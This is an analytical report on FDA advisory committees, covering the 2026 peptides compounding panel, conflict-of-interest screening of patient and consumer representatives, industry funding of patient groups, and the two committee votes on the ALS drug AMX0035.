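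Phillips named no consumer representatives and gave no figures, so the testimony cannot show how common the problem is. The coalition's members also have an interest in the matter, because organisations like them would supply the candidates to fill the seats. Still, the complaint is plausible. If four of the FDA's five criteria are technical, the shortlist will tend to contain academics and research staff from disease charities.

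Patients and consumer organisations can have different interests. A patient with a serious illness may want faster access to a promising drug, while a consumer organisation may put more weight on proof that the drug works and on what happens to people who take it needlessly. If a patient advocate fills the consumer seat, the panel has two people inclined to argue for access and perhaps nobody whose job is to ask for better evidence.

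### The peptides panel

A two-day FDA meeting in July 2026 shows how much the choice of members can matter. The FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee had to advise whether to add seven peptides to the "503A bulks list". Peptides are short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics and influencers promote for healing injuries, building muscle and looking younger. The list contains ingredients that compounding pharmacies may use in the medicines they mix to order for individual patients. In 2023 the FDA had in effect barred these pharmacies from supplying the seven because of possible safety risks. Kennedy, whose health department includes the FDA, calls himself a "big fan" of peptides and had promised to lift the restrictions.

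Earlier versions of the committee had rejected several peptides as too risky. Most of their members were academics from universities such as Duke, Harvard and Johns Hopkins, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026), a report from the Associated Press. In April and May 2026 the FDA appointed nine new members for terms of about four years. The FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee Roster*, updated on 29 June, lists only three other voting members and a non-voting industry representative. The consumer and chair seats were empty, although the same page listed zero vacancies.

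Several of the new members earned their living from peptides. Haleem Mohammed ran clinics in Florida that sold peptide injections. Gabriel Alizaidy charged $500 for consultations on peptides and hormones, and promoted them on Instagram and TikTok. Bobby Harshbarger, a Tennessee state senator, worked as a pharmacist in a family business that sold compounded medicines. Federal law requires the committee to include people from pharmacy and physician organisations, so some members were bound to have experience of the compounding business. The law also requires a member from a consumer organisation, but that seat was vacant in late June.

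The week before the meeting, *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on the panel. The trade publication BioCentury counted seven members with ties to peptide businesses (*Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility*, 2026). A few days before the meeting, the FDA added several experts, including academics without such ties, according to *FDA reviews peptide injections favored by RFK Jr. and wellness influencers* (Perrone, 2026).

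The FDA's *Meeting Roster* (2026) lists the final membership of 20 people, 19 of whom could vote on at least one peptide. Eleven of the voters were standing members, including eight of the nine appointed that spring. The other eight were temporary, and five were specialists who joined for only one or two peptides. The remaining three were a cancer pharmacologist, a consumer representative and a patient representative.

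Neither the consumer nor the patient representative was an obvious choice for a review of peptides. The consumer representative, Todd Durham, was a senior vice-president for research at the Foundation Fighting Blindness. The critics at the 2024 listening session had complained about people from patient groups filling the consumer seat. The patient representative, Josh Mailman, led two organisations concerned with neuroendocrine tumours, whereas the FDA was reviewing the peptides for other conditions, including ulcerative colitis, obesity, insomnia and migraine. Either man may have been an excellent member, but the FDA seems to have filled the seats with available people rather than looking for people who had used peptides or been harmed by them.

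FDA scientists opposed all seven peptides. For BPC-157, the only trial they found on ulcerative colitis was a conference abstract covering 46 people, who received the substance as an enema rather than by injection. They found no human studies of KPV, according to Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*. The committee still backed six of the seven. The table shows the results, the number of people the roster entitled to vote on each peptide, and the uses listed on the FDA's official meeting page, *July 23-24, 2026* (2026).

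| Peptide | Uses under review | Entitled to vote | Of whom standing members appointed in spring 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | 15 | 8 | Backed, 8 to 6 with one abstention |
| KPV | Wounds and inflammatory conditions | 15 | 8 | Backed, 8 to 6 with one abstention |
| TB-500 | Wounds | 15 | 8 | Backed |
| MOTs-C | Obesity and osteoporosis | 14 | 8 | Backed |
| Emideltide | Opioid withdrawal, chronic insomnia and narcolepsy | 14 | 7 | Rejected |
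| Semax | Cerebral ischaemia, migraine and trigeminal neuralgia | 14 | 8 | Backed |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | 12 | 7 | Backed |

The new members had a majority on every peptide that the committee backed. On emideltide, the one it rejected, they had half the votes, because Mohammed was not on the roster for that item. This could be a coincidence, since the evidence for emideltide was especially weak and came from patients who had received it intravenously, while the proposal was for an injection under the skin. The roster also doesn't record how each person voted. But Semuels reported that the votes for BPC-157 came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies, which stood to gain from wider use. ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026) found that six of the eight new members ran clinics offering peptides.

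Members who voted yes argued that people were already buying peptides from unregulated sellers, with no doctor involved and no assurance of what was in the vial. A licensed pharmacy would at least have to confirm where the ingredients came from and test them for contamination. Mohammed asked whether refusing would do "greater harm" by pushing patients to the grey market, and cited "medical freedom" as a reason for voting yes.

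Opponents replied that demand cannot replace evidence. Elizabeth Rebello, an anaesthesiologist who had served on the committee since 2018, worried that the panel was responding to "market-induced demand". Adriane Fugh-Berman, a pharmacology professor who spoke in the public session, asked whether the government would endorse making heroin because it would be cleaner than the street version. The comparison is unfair because the dangers of peptides are mostly unknown, but it shows the weak point in the argument. If popularity on the grey market is enough to get a substance onto the list, sellers can get it listed by creating demand.

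Choosing between these positions means weighing known harm from unregulated sellers against unknown harm from the drugs themselves. Consumers and patients have as good a claim to make that judgment as anyone. On this panel they had two of the 15 votes on BPC-157, while people with a financial interest in the answer had several. The clinic owners may have been sincere, since they see satisfied customers every week, and patients who were harmed or gave up have less reason to return. A panel can benefit from hearing such people without giving them votes, as the FDA's own rule for industry representatives shows. That rule didn't apply to the owners because they sat as medical and pharmacy experts.

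The vote did not change the law. According to National Law Review's *FDA Committee Supports Peptide Compounding* (2026), formally adding the peptides to the list requires new regulations, which can take a long time. In the meantime, the FDA could issue guidance to make compounding easier. The FDA's *Meeting of the Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee* announces another meeting before the end of February 2027. The terms of the three older voting members, including Rebello, were due to end on 30 September 2026. Unless the FDA renews or replaces them, all of the committee's standing voters will be 2026 appointees.

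### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The peptides panel is also a test of the FDA's April 2025 promise of fewer industry employees on its committees and a larger role for patients. Fifteen months later, Donnette Staas, a vice-president of Jazz Pharmaceuticals, still held the industry seat on the compounding committee. Her term began in 2024 and runs to October 2027, so the FDA had evidently not removed every industry member already serving. Staas could not vote, but the people with the strongest commercial interest in peptides could, and most of them owned or worked for clinics and pharmacies, not drug manufacturers.

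A policy based on a member's employer can miss this kind of interest. States, not the FDA, do most of the routine oversight of compounding pharmacies, and a doctor who owns a clinic is not an employee of a drug company. Removing industry representatives could even make a panel less transparent, because audiences know from their title whose interests they represent but can't tell from a listing such as "internal medicine" that a member has an interest to disclose.

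There is also little sign of the larger role for patients, or of a shift of power towards consumers. The peptides meeting had one patient representative among its 19 voters. Two months after the April announcement, the FDA was still advertising 25 consumer seats that it needed to fill immediately. One meeting and one notice can't show how the policy has worked across the whole agency.

The FDA changed course again in the summer of 2026. BioCentury reported that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had decided to restore routine use of advisory committees and to ask them about controversial decisions made under the previous commissioner, Makary. On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a "nationwide recruitment effort" and published two notices, one for scientific and professional members across all committees with vacancies and the other for consumer representatives. Neither was for patient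 representatives, whom the FDA recruits through a separate pool.

Much of this was less new than the announcement implied. The FDA had already published calls for consumer representatives in June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025, and many of the seats had stayed empty. Wider publicity might bring in more candidates, but it won't help much if the obstacle is the technical criteria, a shortage of organisations willing to vote, or delays inside the agency after the vote.

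It is also too early to judge the results. If the FDA kept to the timetable in its earlier notices, organisations that registered in the autumn would return their ballots around the end of January 2027. A consumer representative elected in that vote could only just be in place by the compounding committee's next meeting.

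## Checking members for conflicts of interest

Before each committee meeting, the FDA checks every member except the industry representative for ties to the companies involved. It first looks for a legal conflict of interest, which exists when the member, or certain people and organisations close to them, could gain or lose money from the outcome. It then looks for an appearance issue, a tie that breaks no law but could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality. The FDA publishes its reasons when it excuses a legal conflict, but not when it excuses an appearance issue. This matters for patient and consumer representatives, who seldom have direct financial ties to drug companies but often help run charities that these companies fund.

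### What members have to disclose

Most committee members are special government employees, who file a general financial report, Form OGE 450, every year. Under the FDA's *Instructions for Completing Form OGE 450* (2026), they must list any post they have held in the past 12 months as an officer, director or trustee, including at a nonprofit. The FDA should therefore know if a patient representative sits on a charity's board, but it won't learn from this form who funds the charity.

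Before a meeting, members complete a second form, the *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report for Special Government Employees* (FDA Form 3410, 2001). Staff first list the companies that the outcome could affect, usually the sponsor and the makers of competing products. Members then report their ties to those companies, such as investments, jobs, consulting, grants, patents and paid speaking. In the last box, headed "Other Involvements", they report anything else that could give the appearance of a conflict, such as a lawsuit, a "researcher initiated study" or a gift of research materials. The form is confidential, and a member who knowingly falsifies it can face prosecution.

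### Legal conflicts and waivers

A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for government employees to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests. The interests that count as the employee's own include those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and any organisation where the employee is an officer, director or trustee. So if a charity stands to gain from a decision, the law treats each member of its board as standing to gain too.

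Guidance that the FDA (2008) issued on legal conflicts turns the law into a flowchart. In outline, staff work through four questions:

1. Does the meeting concern a specific product or an identifiable group of companies? A training session or a general talk on statistics raises no conflict.
2. Could the outcome have a "direct and predictable effect" on an interest that the member holds or that the law attributes to them? There must be a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, but the amount is irrelevant.
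3. Does an exemption apply? Diversified mutual funds are exempt, for example. Another exemption covers the use or prescription of medical products for patients, which may help to explain how doctors whose clinics offered peptides could vote on them in July 2026.
4. Does the committee's need for the member outweigh the potential for a conflict? If so, the FDA can grant a waiver. If not, it recuses the member, who then takes no part.

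The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 379d–1* requires the FDA to post each waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting. The notice must state the type and size of the financial interest and the agency's reasons for allowing the member to take part. If the FDA discovers the interest late, it has until the day of the meeting to post the notice.

The 2008 guidance was stricter than this outline. Members with more than $50,000 at stake could not ordinarily get a waiver, and others had to offer "essential expertise" to get one. There was also an annual limit on waivers. In 2012 Congress repealed the provisions behind the expertise test and the annual limit, and told the FDA to publish new guidance on how it reviews members' interests. GAO found in March 2026 that the FDA had still not published the guidance or explained on its website what it does in the meantime. The health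 department accepted GAO's recommendations to set a timetable for the guidance and publish the current procedure.

### Appearance issues and unpublished permissions

The second check comes from a government-wide ethics regulation, usually called Section 502. The FDA's draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016), describes how the agency applies it. The regulation covers more relationships than the criminal law, including consulting work for the sponsor that ended within the past year. It also covers any organisation in which the member is an "active participant". Helping to direct an organisation makes someone an active participant, but paying dues or raising funds does not. The sponsor's money need not relate to the product under review.

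In two other examples from the draft, a patient may have an appearance issue because they were a subject in a trial of the product or were once involved in a lawsuit over it. The rule can therefore apply to a patient whom a drug helped as well as one whom it injured.

The FDA can authorise a member to take part despite an appearance issue if the government's interest in having that person outweighs the concern about impartiality. Staff consider how close and how recent the relationship is, how sensitive the meeting is likely to be, and how hard it would be to find someone else. They can also limit the member's role, for example by letting them join the discussion without voting, or only give a presentation and answer questions about it.

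The FDA has never finalized this guidance, and its website still labels the document "Not for implementation". The regulation still binds the agency, but the public has only a ten-year-old draft to show how staff might use their discretion.

### How the check would treat one patient

Suppose the FDA invites Ruth, a patient representative with heart failure, to a meeting on a new heart drug. She sits unpaid on the board of a heart charity that takes in $1 million a year. Last year $200,000 of this came from the drug's sponsor to pay for a telephone helpline. Ruth owns no shares in any drug company.

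Ruth should list her board seat on her annual form. She should also report the $200,000 on Form 3410, because one question covers the financial links of any organisation she helps to direct. But the boxes below that question are for things like investments, contracts and grants, and she could reasonably think that a gift to a helpline doesn't belong in any of them. That would leave only "Other Involvements", whose examples would mean little to most patients. She may also never have heard about the gift, and members only have to report what they know.

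If Ruth does report it, staff would first consider whether the committee's advice could directly affect the charity's finances. It probably could not, since the sponsor has already paid for the helpline. The hope that a more successful company will give more next year is too speculative to count. Even a campaign by the charity for the drug's approval might not create a legal conflict. A Justice Department opinion, *Financial Interests of Nonprofit Organizations*, concluded that a nonprofit does not have a financial interest in a matter "merely because it spends money on advocacy". But if the sponsor had promised the charity another payment once the FDA approved the drug, Ruth would have a legal conflict and need a waiver.

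She does have an appearance issue. The FDA's draft includes almost the same case, a member on the board of a nonprofit that receives donations from the sponsor. Several facts would count in Ruth's favour:

- The charity has taken no position on the drug.
- She receives none of the sponsor's money herself.
- The sponsor sells many other products.
- The meeting is uncontroversial.
- Other people with comparable experience have closer ties.

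The list leaves out how heavily the charity depends on the sponsor. A charity that gets a fifth of its income from one company has more reason to keep that company happy than one that gets a hundredth. The omission is odd because the draft includes dependence in a parallel example about a medical school dean whose university has a grant from the sponsor. Staff could still consider the charity's dependence in Ruth's case, since the lists are only illustrations.

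If the FDA lets Ruth vote, the public won't learn that she needed permission. If she had instead owned $30,000 of the sponsor's shares and received a waiver, anyone could have read about both two weeks before the meeting. Under these rules, the public would learn about a fairly small personal investment but not about a much larger gift to the charity she helps to run.

### How often the FDA excludes or excuses members

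The FDA seems to authorise members with appearance issues more often than it grants waivers. At the 17 opioid-related meetings that GAO audited, the FDA recused members 15 times, authorised members with appearance issues to take part seven times and granted one waiver. GAO thought these results were comparable to those of the other committees it reviewed.

Waivers get most of the attention because the public can see them. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, Lurie (2024), a former FDA official who now runs a public health advocacy group, pointed out that the FDA generally keeps its reasons for recusing members secret. In his experience, it recuses more members than it grants waivers to. He suggested that people therefore judge the screening only by the members with conflicts whom it lets through.

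The controls on direct financial ties have probably had some effect. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined the committee on gastrointestinal drugs from 1998 to 2018. Members with declared conflicts cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and about a tenth from 2016. After 2005, none of the declared conflicts involved the sponsor. But these figures come from members' own declarations and cover mainly doctors with personal interests such as shares or consulting fees.

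### Ties through patient groups

Kanter and Mankowitz published the fullest count of ties like Ruth's in October 2026, in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. It covers 234 voting meetings of 12 FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. They took the names of 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives from meeting rosters and transcripts, then searched online for the groups in which each person was active. They counted leaders and people with repeated involvement, but not those who had only donated or joined a short campaign. They then looked for drug companies among each group's donors in the year of the meeting.

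| Share of meetings with a tied representative | Patient representative | Consumer representative | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group received money from any drug company | 25.8% | 17.4% | 38.0% |
| Group received money from the sponsor | About 7% | About 5% | 10.7% |
| Highest committee, any drug company | 52.6% (heart and kidney) | 88.9% (nervous system) | |
| Highest committee, sponsor | 15.8% (heart and kidney) | 26.7% (arthritis) | |

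The committees varied widely. The skin and eye drug committee had no meetings that included a patient representative with ties, and five of the 12 committees had none that included a consumer representative with ties. But on four committees, more than half of the meetings included a consumer representative with ties, according to the university's announcement of the study, *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026). One of the four was the gastrointestinal committee, at 67 percent, whose declared conflicts with sponsors had disappeared years earlier.

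Percentages for single committees can be misleading. The 39 consumer representatives covered 224 meetings, an average of nearly six each, so most of a committee's percentage could come from one long-serving representative whose charity has potential conflicts of interest.

The study also supports the critics who told the FDA in 2024 that people from patient groups were filling consumer seats. Of the 39 consumer representatives, 19 were active in a patient group or medical research foundation, and 14 of them held a senior post such as founder or board member.

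The audience at a meeting often had no way to know about these ties. Kanter and Mankowitz found that many representatives' roles in sponsor-funded groups went unmentioned. Even when a representative names their charity, the FDA has no procedure for telling the public who funds it. The agency may have known about some of the ties and allowed them, since an earlier study that Kanter and Mankowitz cite found that it issues Section 502 permissions at 27 percent of meetings.

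Kanter and Mankowitz think their figures are too low. They could find only what people and charities had put online, and they assumed that a group that published no donor list had no drug-company donors. They also left out money from device companies. Their data stop in 2022, but the rates had been steady or rising until then.

Other features of the method may overstate the conflicts. The study counted all gifts equally, whether they were small or large, and whether they came from the drug's maker, a company with no stake in the drug, or a competitor that might have preferred the committee to reject it. Because the study matched gifts to meetings by calendar year, some of the money may have arrived after the vote. The 10.7 percent figure is therefore the more worrying of the two main results, since it concerns the company whose product was under review. The study did not test whether any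 of these ties changed a vote.

An earlier study by Graham and colleagues found ties in 19 percent of representatives' appearances between 2009 and 2012. That is about half the new figure, but it is a share of appearances, not of meetings. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on the subject, reports 61 conflicted appearances out of 315, at 167 meetings. If each conflicted appearance had been at a different meeting, 37 percent of meetings would have had one.

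The two results are not equal, because Graham and colleagues included personal ties such as consulting. Relationships between companies and patient groups accounted for only 9 percent of appearances, or at most 17 percent of meetings. The newer study probably found more because it searched more widely. In the earlier study, only seven of the 61 conflicts involved the maker of the main drug under discussion, and the rest involved competitors.

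### Industry money in patient groups

Ties like these are hard to avoid because many patient groups take money from industry. Kanter and Mankowitz cite surveys in which 68 percent of US patient organisations, and 83 percent of the largest ones, received donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies. About 12 percent got more than half their income from industry. Across the studies that Khabsa and colleagues reviewed, typically only 29 percent of the groups with known industry funding acknowledged it on their websites.

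The review also describes some notorious cases. The American Pain Foundation, which played down the dangers of opioid painkillers, got 90 percent of its 2010 funding from drug and device companies. It closed in 2012 after a US Senate committee asked about its links with opioid makers. In Quebec, a cancer coalition successfully lobbied the government to pay for three lung cancer drugs that an official evaluation had rejected as poor value. The coalition's 13 drug-company funders included the makers of all three, and its records contained no sign that it had ever pressed companies to lower prices. Journalists and researchers investigated these groups because something looked wrong, so these cases may not be typical.

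Studies of speakers at the FDA's public hearings, many of whom are patients or work for patient groups, provide more systematic evidence. In one study of 103 speakers at cancer drug meetings, 30 percent disclosed a financial tie, and none of those who opposed approval reported a tie to the sponsor. Another study found ties in 25 percent of 112 appearances at meetings on anaesthetics and painkillers. Speakers who disclosed a conflict had about six times the odds of supporting approval, but the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from just over one to 28.

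These results don't show that money changed anyone's mind. Many of the ties were travel expenses, and a company would naturally pay for grateful patients to attend. That explanation is less convincing for committee members, because the FDA selects them, not the sponsor. But a sponsor could still fund the groups that some patients lead, and so influence which patients become well known enough for the FDA to notice.

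### Whether to exclude people with ties

If the FDA barred anyone whose group takes money from the sponsor, or from any drug company, it might lose the best-informed people, since its own criteria favour patients who are active in such groups. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* reports the same objection to excluding scientists, since the leading experts are often already involved in the work under review. Excluding trial participants would be an even greater loss, because hardly anyone else has taken an unapproved drug.

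A ban limited to the sponsor's money seems manageable, since by Kanter and Mankowitz's count nearly 90 percent of meetings had no representative with such a tie. A ban covering all drug companies would have left 62 percent unaffected. About four in ten patient representatives had no traceable role in any group, so the FDA can evidently find patients outside the usual organisations. Finding them may be impossible for a rare disease with one charity and a few hundred patients.

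Many groups would also struggle to refuse the money. If only 12 percent get more than half their income from industry, most have other sources, but losing even a fifth of their income could close a service like Ruth's helpline. To keep its leaders eligible, a group would have to turn down donations long before it knew which drug the FDA would review or whom the agency would invite. Few boards would give up a helpline for a small chance of a panel seat.

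Strict rules can also exclude critics. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and seven other groups objected in *Comments on the FDA’s Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues* that the FDA was already removing members for "intellectual bias", a phrase that the draft doesn't contain. An advocate who has publicly questioned a drug and a patient whose charity has campaigned for it both have views about it. The FDA generally keeps its permissions and its reasons for recusal secret, so outsiders can't check whether it treats the two alike.

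Letting members with substantial ties speak but not vote, as NICE does with all its patient experts, would be more proportionate. The FDA's draft already permits this, and sponsors would have less to gain from funding a member's group. Taking away the vote seems reasonable if the sponsor provides a fifth of the group's income, but excessive if it once gave a large charity a few thousand dollars.

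### Possible remedies

The easiest improvement would be a clearer form. Kanter and Mankowitz calculate that "Other Involvements" takes up about 2 percent of Form 3410, and they want explicit questions about patient groups. The FDA could ask members which groups they help to run, whether any company on the list gave those groups money in the past year, and what share of each group's income it provided. Since members may not know, staff could also check the group's annual report, as the two researchers did. Lurie asked whether the FDA routinely consults Open Payments, a federal database of company payments. The database covers doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals, so it would miss most gifts to charities.

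Publishing Section 502 permissions would do more for public trust, but FDA officials told GAO that federal ethics regulations generally prohibit it. Lurie nevertheless wants the ties disclosed, partly because outsiders who discover them tend to accuse the FDA of hiding conflicts. The U.S. Code already overrides the usual confidentiality rule for waivers, and Congress could extend that override to these permissions. Until then, the FDA could invite members to disclose such ties voluntarily at the start of a meeting. Some patients might dislike having their charity's finances discussed in public, but they could at least explain them.

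Neither change would make patient groups less dependent on companies. Public grants could, especially if groups had to refuse industry money to get them. But the grants would be expensive, and a group that relied on the government might hesitate to criticise a government agency. Outside evaluators of AI companies face the same difficulty when those companies pay them.

It would probably be cheaper to spend public money finding and training patients with no ties. By law, the FDA must already ask patient groups, product developers and others for possible committee members at least every 180 days. Patient groups and developers are likely to suggest people who are already well connected. The FDA could also ask hospital clinics, which treat many patients who have never joined a patient group.

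## Running the meeting and judging whether patient and consumer members matter

Once the FDA has cleared its members, a drug committee usually meets for a day, hears from the company and the agency's reviewers, and votes. Patient and consumer representatives seldom decide the result, and the main studies of FDA voting don't separate their votes from the experts'. Transcripts of individual meetings are more informative. In 2022 one committee voted twice on AMX0035, a drug for the fatal nerve disease amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Nine members, including a man with ALS, voted both times and explained their votes.

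### From public notice to vote

The FDA must announce a meeting in the *Federal Register* at least 15 days ahead, and it often gives more notice. *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2022) appeared 41 days before the first ALS meeting, and the notice for the second appeared 35 days ahead. The public can send written comments, and one committee member said 1,288 had come in for the second meeting.

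Committee members then receive their briefing papers. For the first ALS meeting, the FDA (2022) put its own material and the company's into one document, with a warning that its reviewers' conclusions might not be final. Both meetings then followed much the same order, which the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes* (2022) set out:

1. The members introduce themselves, and an official reads a statement about conflicts of interest.
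2. A senior FDA official explains why the agency wants advice.
3. The company presents its case and takes questions.
4. FDA reviewers present their assessment and take questions.
5. Members of the public speak at the open public hearing.
6. The committee turns to the FDA's questions and votes, and members give their reasons.

At the second meeting, 23 speakers or pairs of speakers spoke at the hearing. Their testimony fills 73 pages of the transcript, while the committee's discussion and vote fill 58. The committee therefore hears at length from patients shortly before it votes, even if none of its members is a patient.

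The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that everyone vote at the same moment, because members voting in turn might follow those who voted before them, especially in front of a passionate audience. At both ALS meetings, an official read out the totals, and each member then stated their name and vote. Robert Califf wanted to play down votes but met resistance inside the FDA. Peter Stein, who directed its Office of New Drugs, told a meeting that voting makes members explain themselves, RAPS reported. Committee members seem to agree. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87 percent of 30 interviewees gave voting the highest rating for importance.

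Patients can best influence their colleagues before the vote. Kanter and Mankowitz quote the FDA as saying that a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion". The 2008 guidance therefore tells the chair to draw out everyone's views first, including those of non-voting members. At the first ALS meeting, the chair instead read out the question, asked whether anyone had concerns about the wording, and went straight to the vote. Mark Weston, the patient representative, made a useful point only after his colleagues had voted. He called the trial's main measure, a questionnaire about physical abilities that he had filled in many times, "a very subjective instrument".

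### How the question affects the answer

A member's vote can depend on how FDA staff phrase the question. Suppose a patient thinks the evidence for a drug is weak but would take it anyway. That patient could honestly vote no if the FDA asks whether the company has proved that the drug works, and yes if it asks whether the drug should be available.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases in which the FDA went against its advisers. The agency asked them whether it should delay approving two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until it had more trial results. The advisers voted for delay, but the agency approved both drugs before the results came in. A vote to delay is a milder objection than a vote that a drug doesn't work, and may be easier to overrule.

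The 2008 guidance says that voting questions should have few qualifiers and should not be leading. It also says that the chair should invite members to ask what a question means before voting starts. A patient or consumer member can then point out that the question leaves something out. The chair may add a question to the vote after checking with FDA officials.

### What one vote can decide

A vote is decisive if changing it would change the result. On a 13-member panel where everyone votes yes or no and the majority decides, the patient representative's vote is decisive only if the other 12 members split six to six.

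Suppose each of those 12 votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. There are 924 ways to choose which six vote yes, and each has probability p⁶ × (1 − p)⁶. The chance of an even split is therefore:

924 × p⁶ × (1 − p)⁶

If p is 0.5, this comes to 924 ÷ 4,096, or 22.6 percent. If p is 0.7, it is 924 × 0.21⁶, or 7.9 percent.

Now suppose that the patient and consumer representatives always vote together. Their two votes are decisive if five or six of the other 11 members vote yes, because the pair can then either lift the total to seven or more or leave it short. There are 462 ways to get five yes votes and 462 ways to get six, so the chance is:

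462 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁶ + 462 × p⁶ × (1 − p)⁵ = 462 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁵

| Chance that each other member votes yes | One vote is decisive | Two votes cast together are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.6% | 45.1% |
| 70% | 7.9% | 18.9% |

These figures probably overstate the representatives' influence, because panel members read the same papers and listen to the same presentations, so their votes aren't independent. Suppose half the drugs sent to a panel are strong and half are weak, and each member votes yes with probability 0.9 on a strong drug and 0.1 on a weak one. Members still vote yes half the time overall, but one vote is now decisive at only about one meeting in 2,000.

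The FDA's record also suggests that close votes are fairly rare. Only four of the 219 votes on new drugs that Daval and colleagues counted were tied. If members had voted by coin toss, and half the panels had an even number of voters, more than 20 votes would have been tied. Kanter and Mankowitz cite a finding that at least 60 percent of votes are not unanimous, but that includes results such as 12 to 1, which no single member could have changed.

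The calculation also ignores persuasion, which could matter as much as the vote. On the panel where the other 12 members are each 50 percent likely to vote yes, changing the patient representative's vote from no to yes raises the drug's chance of a majority from 39 to 61 percent. If the representative's arguments also make each of the others 60 percent likely to vote yes, the chance rises to 84 percent. A consumer representative on a device panel has no vote but can still persuade the members who do.

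### What the studies of votes can show

A representative who tips a committee's vote has more effect if the FDA follows it. The agency eventually approved nearly all the new drugs that its committees favoured from 2010 to 2021, but also a third of those they opposed. Tipping a vote towards approval may have more effect than tipping it the other way, although some of the drugs that committees opposed may have gained better evidence later.

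The FDA seldom asks a committee to vote again on the same drug. Daval and colleagues found eight repeat votes in 12 years. Six turned a rejection into a recommendation to approve, two confirmed an earlier favourable vote, and the FDA approved all eight drugs. Patients lose far more influence when the FDA doesn't call a meeting than when they narrowly lose a vote, and Daval and colleagues also found that meetings became much rarer. The total fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021, and the number with a vote on approving a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021.

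Daval and colleagues did not examine how non-expert members affected the results. In their study of the gastrointestinal drug committee, Khan and colleagues found that members with medical degrees were no more or less likely to vote yes than members without them. But the members without medical degrees included scientists and pharmacists as well as patients, and the researchers did not test the patient and consumer votes separately. Patient representatives cast only 27 of the 476 votes analysed, and consumer representatives cast 28, so a separate test of the patient votes could have detected only a large difference. If 65 percent of the patient votes had been favourable, the margin of error would have been about 18 percentage points either way.

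Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, compared temporary members with permanent ones at 88 meetings. The majority of temporary members disagreed with the FDA's later action 11 times, and in nine of those cases they had favoured putting the drug on the market or keeping it there. The majority of permanent members disagreed 17 times, and had favoured this in ten of them. Patient representatives are usually temporary members, but these figures don't show whether they favour access, because the study did not separate them from the other temporary members. Each meeting had seven or eight temporary members on average, most of them presumably specialists.

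### Two votes on AMX0035

People with ALS gradually lose the use of their muscles, and most die within a few years of diagnosis. Amylyx, which made AMX0035, based its application on CENTAUR, a trial of 137 patients. Those on the drug lost physical abilities more slowly than those on a placebo. A later analysis suggested that people who had started on the drug lived about 4.8 months longer. FDA staff confirmed the trial's main result but did not find it highly persuasive. A larger trial, PHOENIX, was expected to produce clearer evidence in 2024.

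On 30 March 2022 the FDA asked the committee whether the data "establish a conclusion" that the drug was effective. The committee voted no by six to four. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes* (2022), members who voted no objected to the small sample, problems with randomisation and blinding, and the handling of missing data. Both lay members voted yes, as did two of the eight experts.

Even the experts read the question differently. In the FDA (2022) transcript, the statistician Dean Follmann said he thought it set a slightly lower bar than "substantial evidence", the legal standard for approval, and he voted yes. The neurologist Kenneth Fischbeck thought the FDA had asked for substantial evidence, and he voted no.

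Amylyx then sent in new survival analyses and some laboratory results from a trial in Alzheimer's disease. The FDA called the committee back on 7 September. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's neuroscience office, opened the meeting with a long speech, recorded in the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). He said the new survival analyses shared many of the earlier one's problems, but that the rules allowed the "broadest flexibility" for life-threatening diseases, which meant accepting a higher risk of approving a drug that didn't work. He noted that the FDA had approved riluzole, an older ALS drug, after two trials had missed their main goal.

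Dunn then asked Amylyx's chief executives to say publicly whether they would withdraw the drug if PHOENIX failed. One of them, Justin Klee, promised that they would. Merit Cudkowicz, a standing member of the committee, spoke for the company that day and did not take part as a member.

This time the committee held a discussion before voting. The FDA had also changed the question to ask whether the evidence was "sufficient to support approval", and it told members they could consider the seriousness of ALS, the lack of good treatments and the ongoing PHOENIX trial. These additions fit poorly with the FDA's own advice to use few qualifiers.

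Caleb Alexander, an epidemiologist on the committee, asked whether the new question was still about substantial evidence. Teresa Buracchio of the FDA said it was. Dunn then said that "we certainly are asking a different question here" and that only regulators could decide whether substantial evidence existed. Nobody asked him to reconcile the two answers. The committee voted yes, seven to two.

| Member | Role | March | September | Main reasons given in September |
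|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Weston | Patient representative | Yes | Yes | People with ALS accept high risks and need wider access |
| Dawndra Jones | Consumer representative | Yes | Absent | |
| Avindra Nath | Neurologist | Yes | Yes | The detailed analyses and the FDA's criteria |
| Dean Follmann | Statistician | Yes | Yes | Similar evidence to March, with a better survival estimate |
| Bryan Traynor | Neurologist | No | Yes | New data and the company's promise to withdraw |
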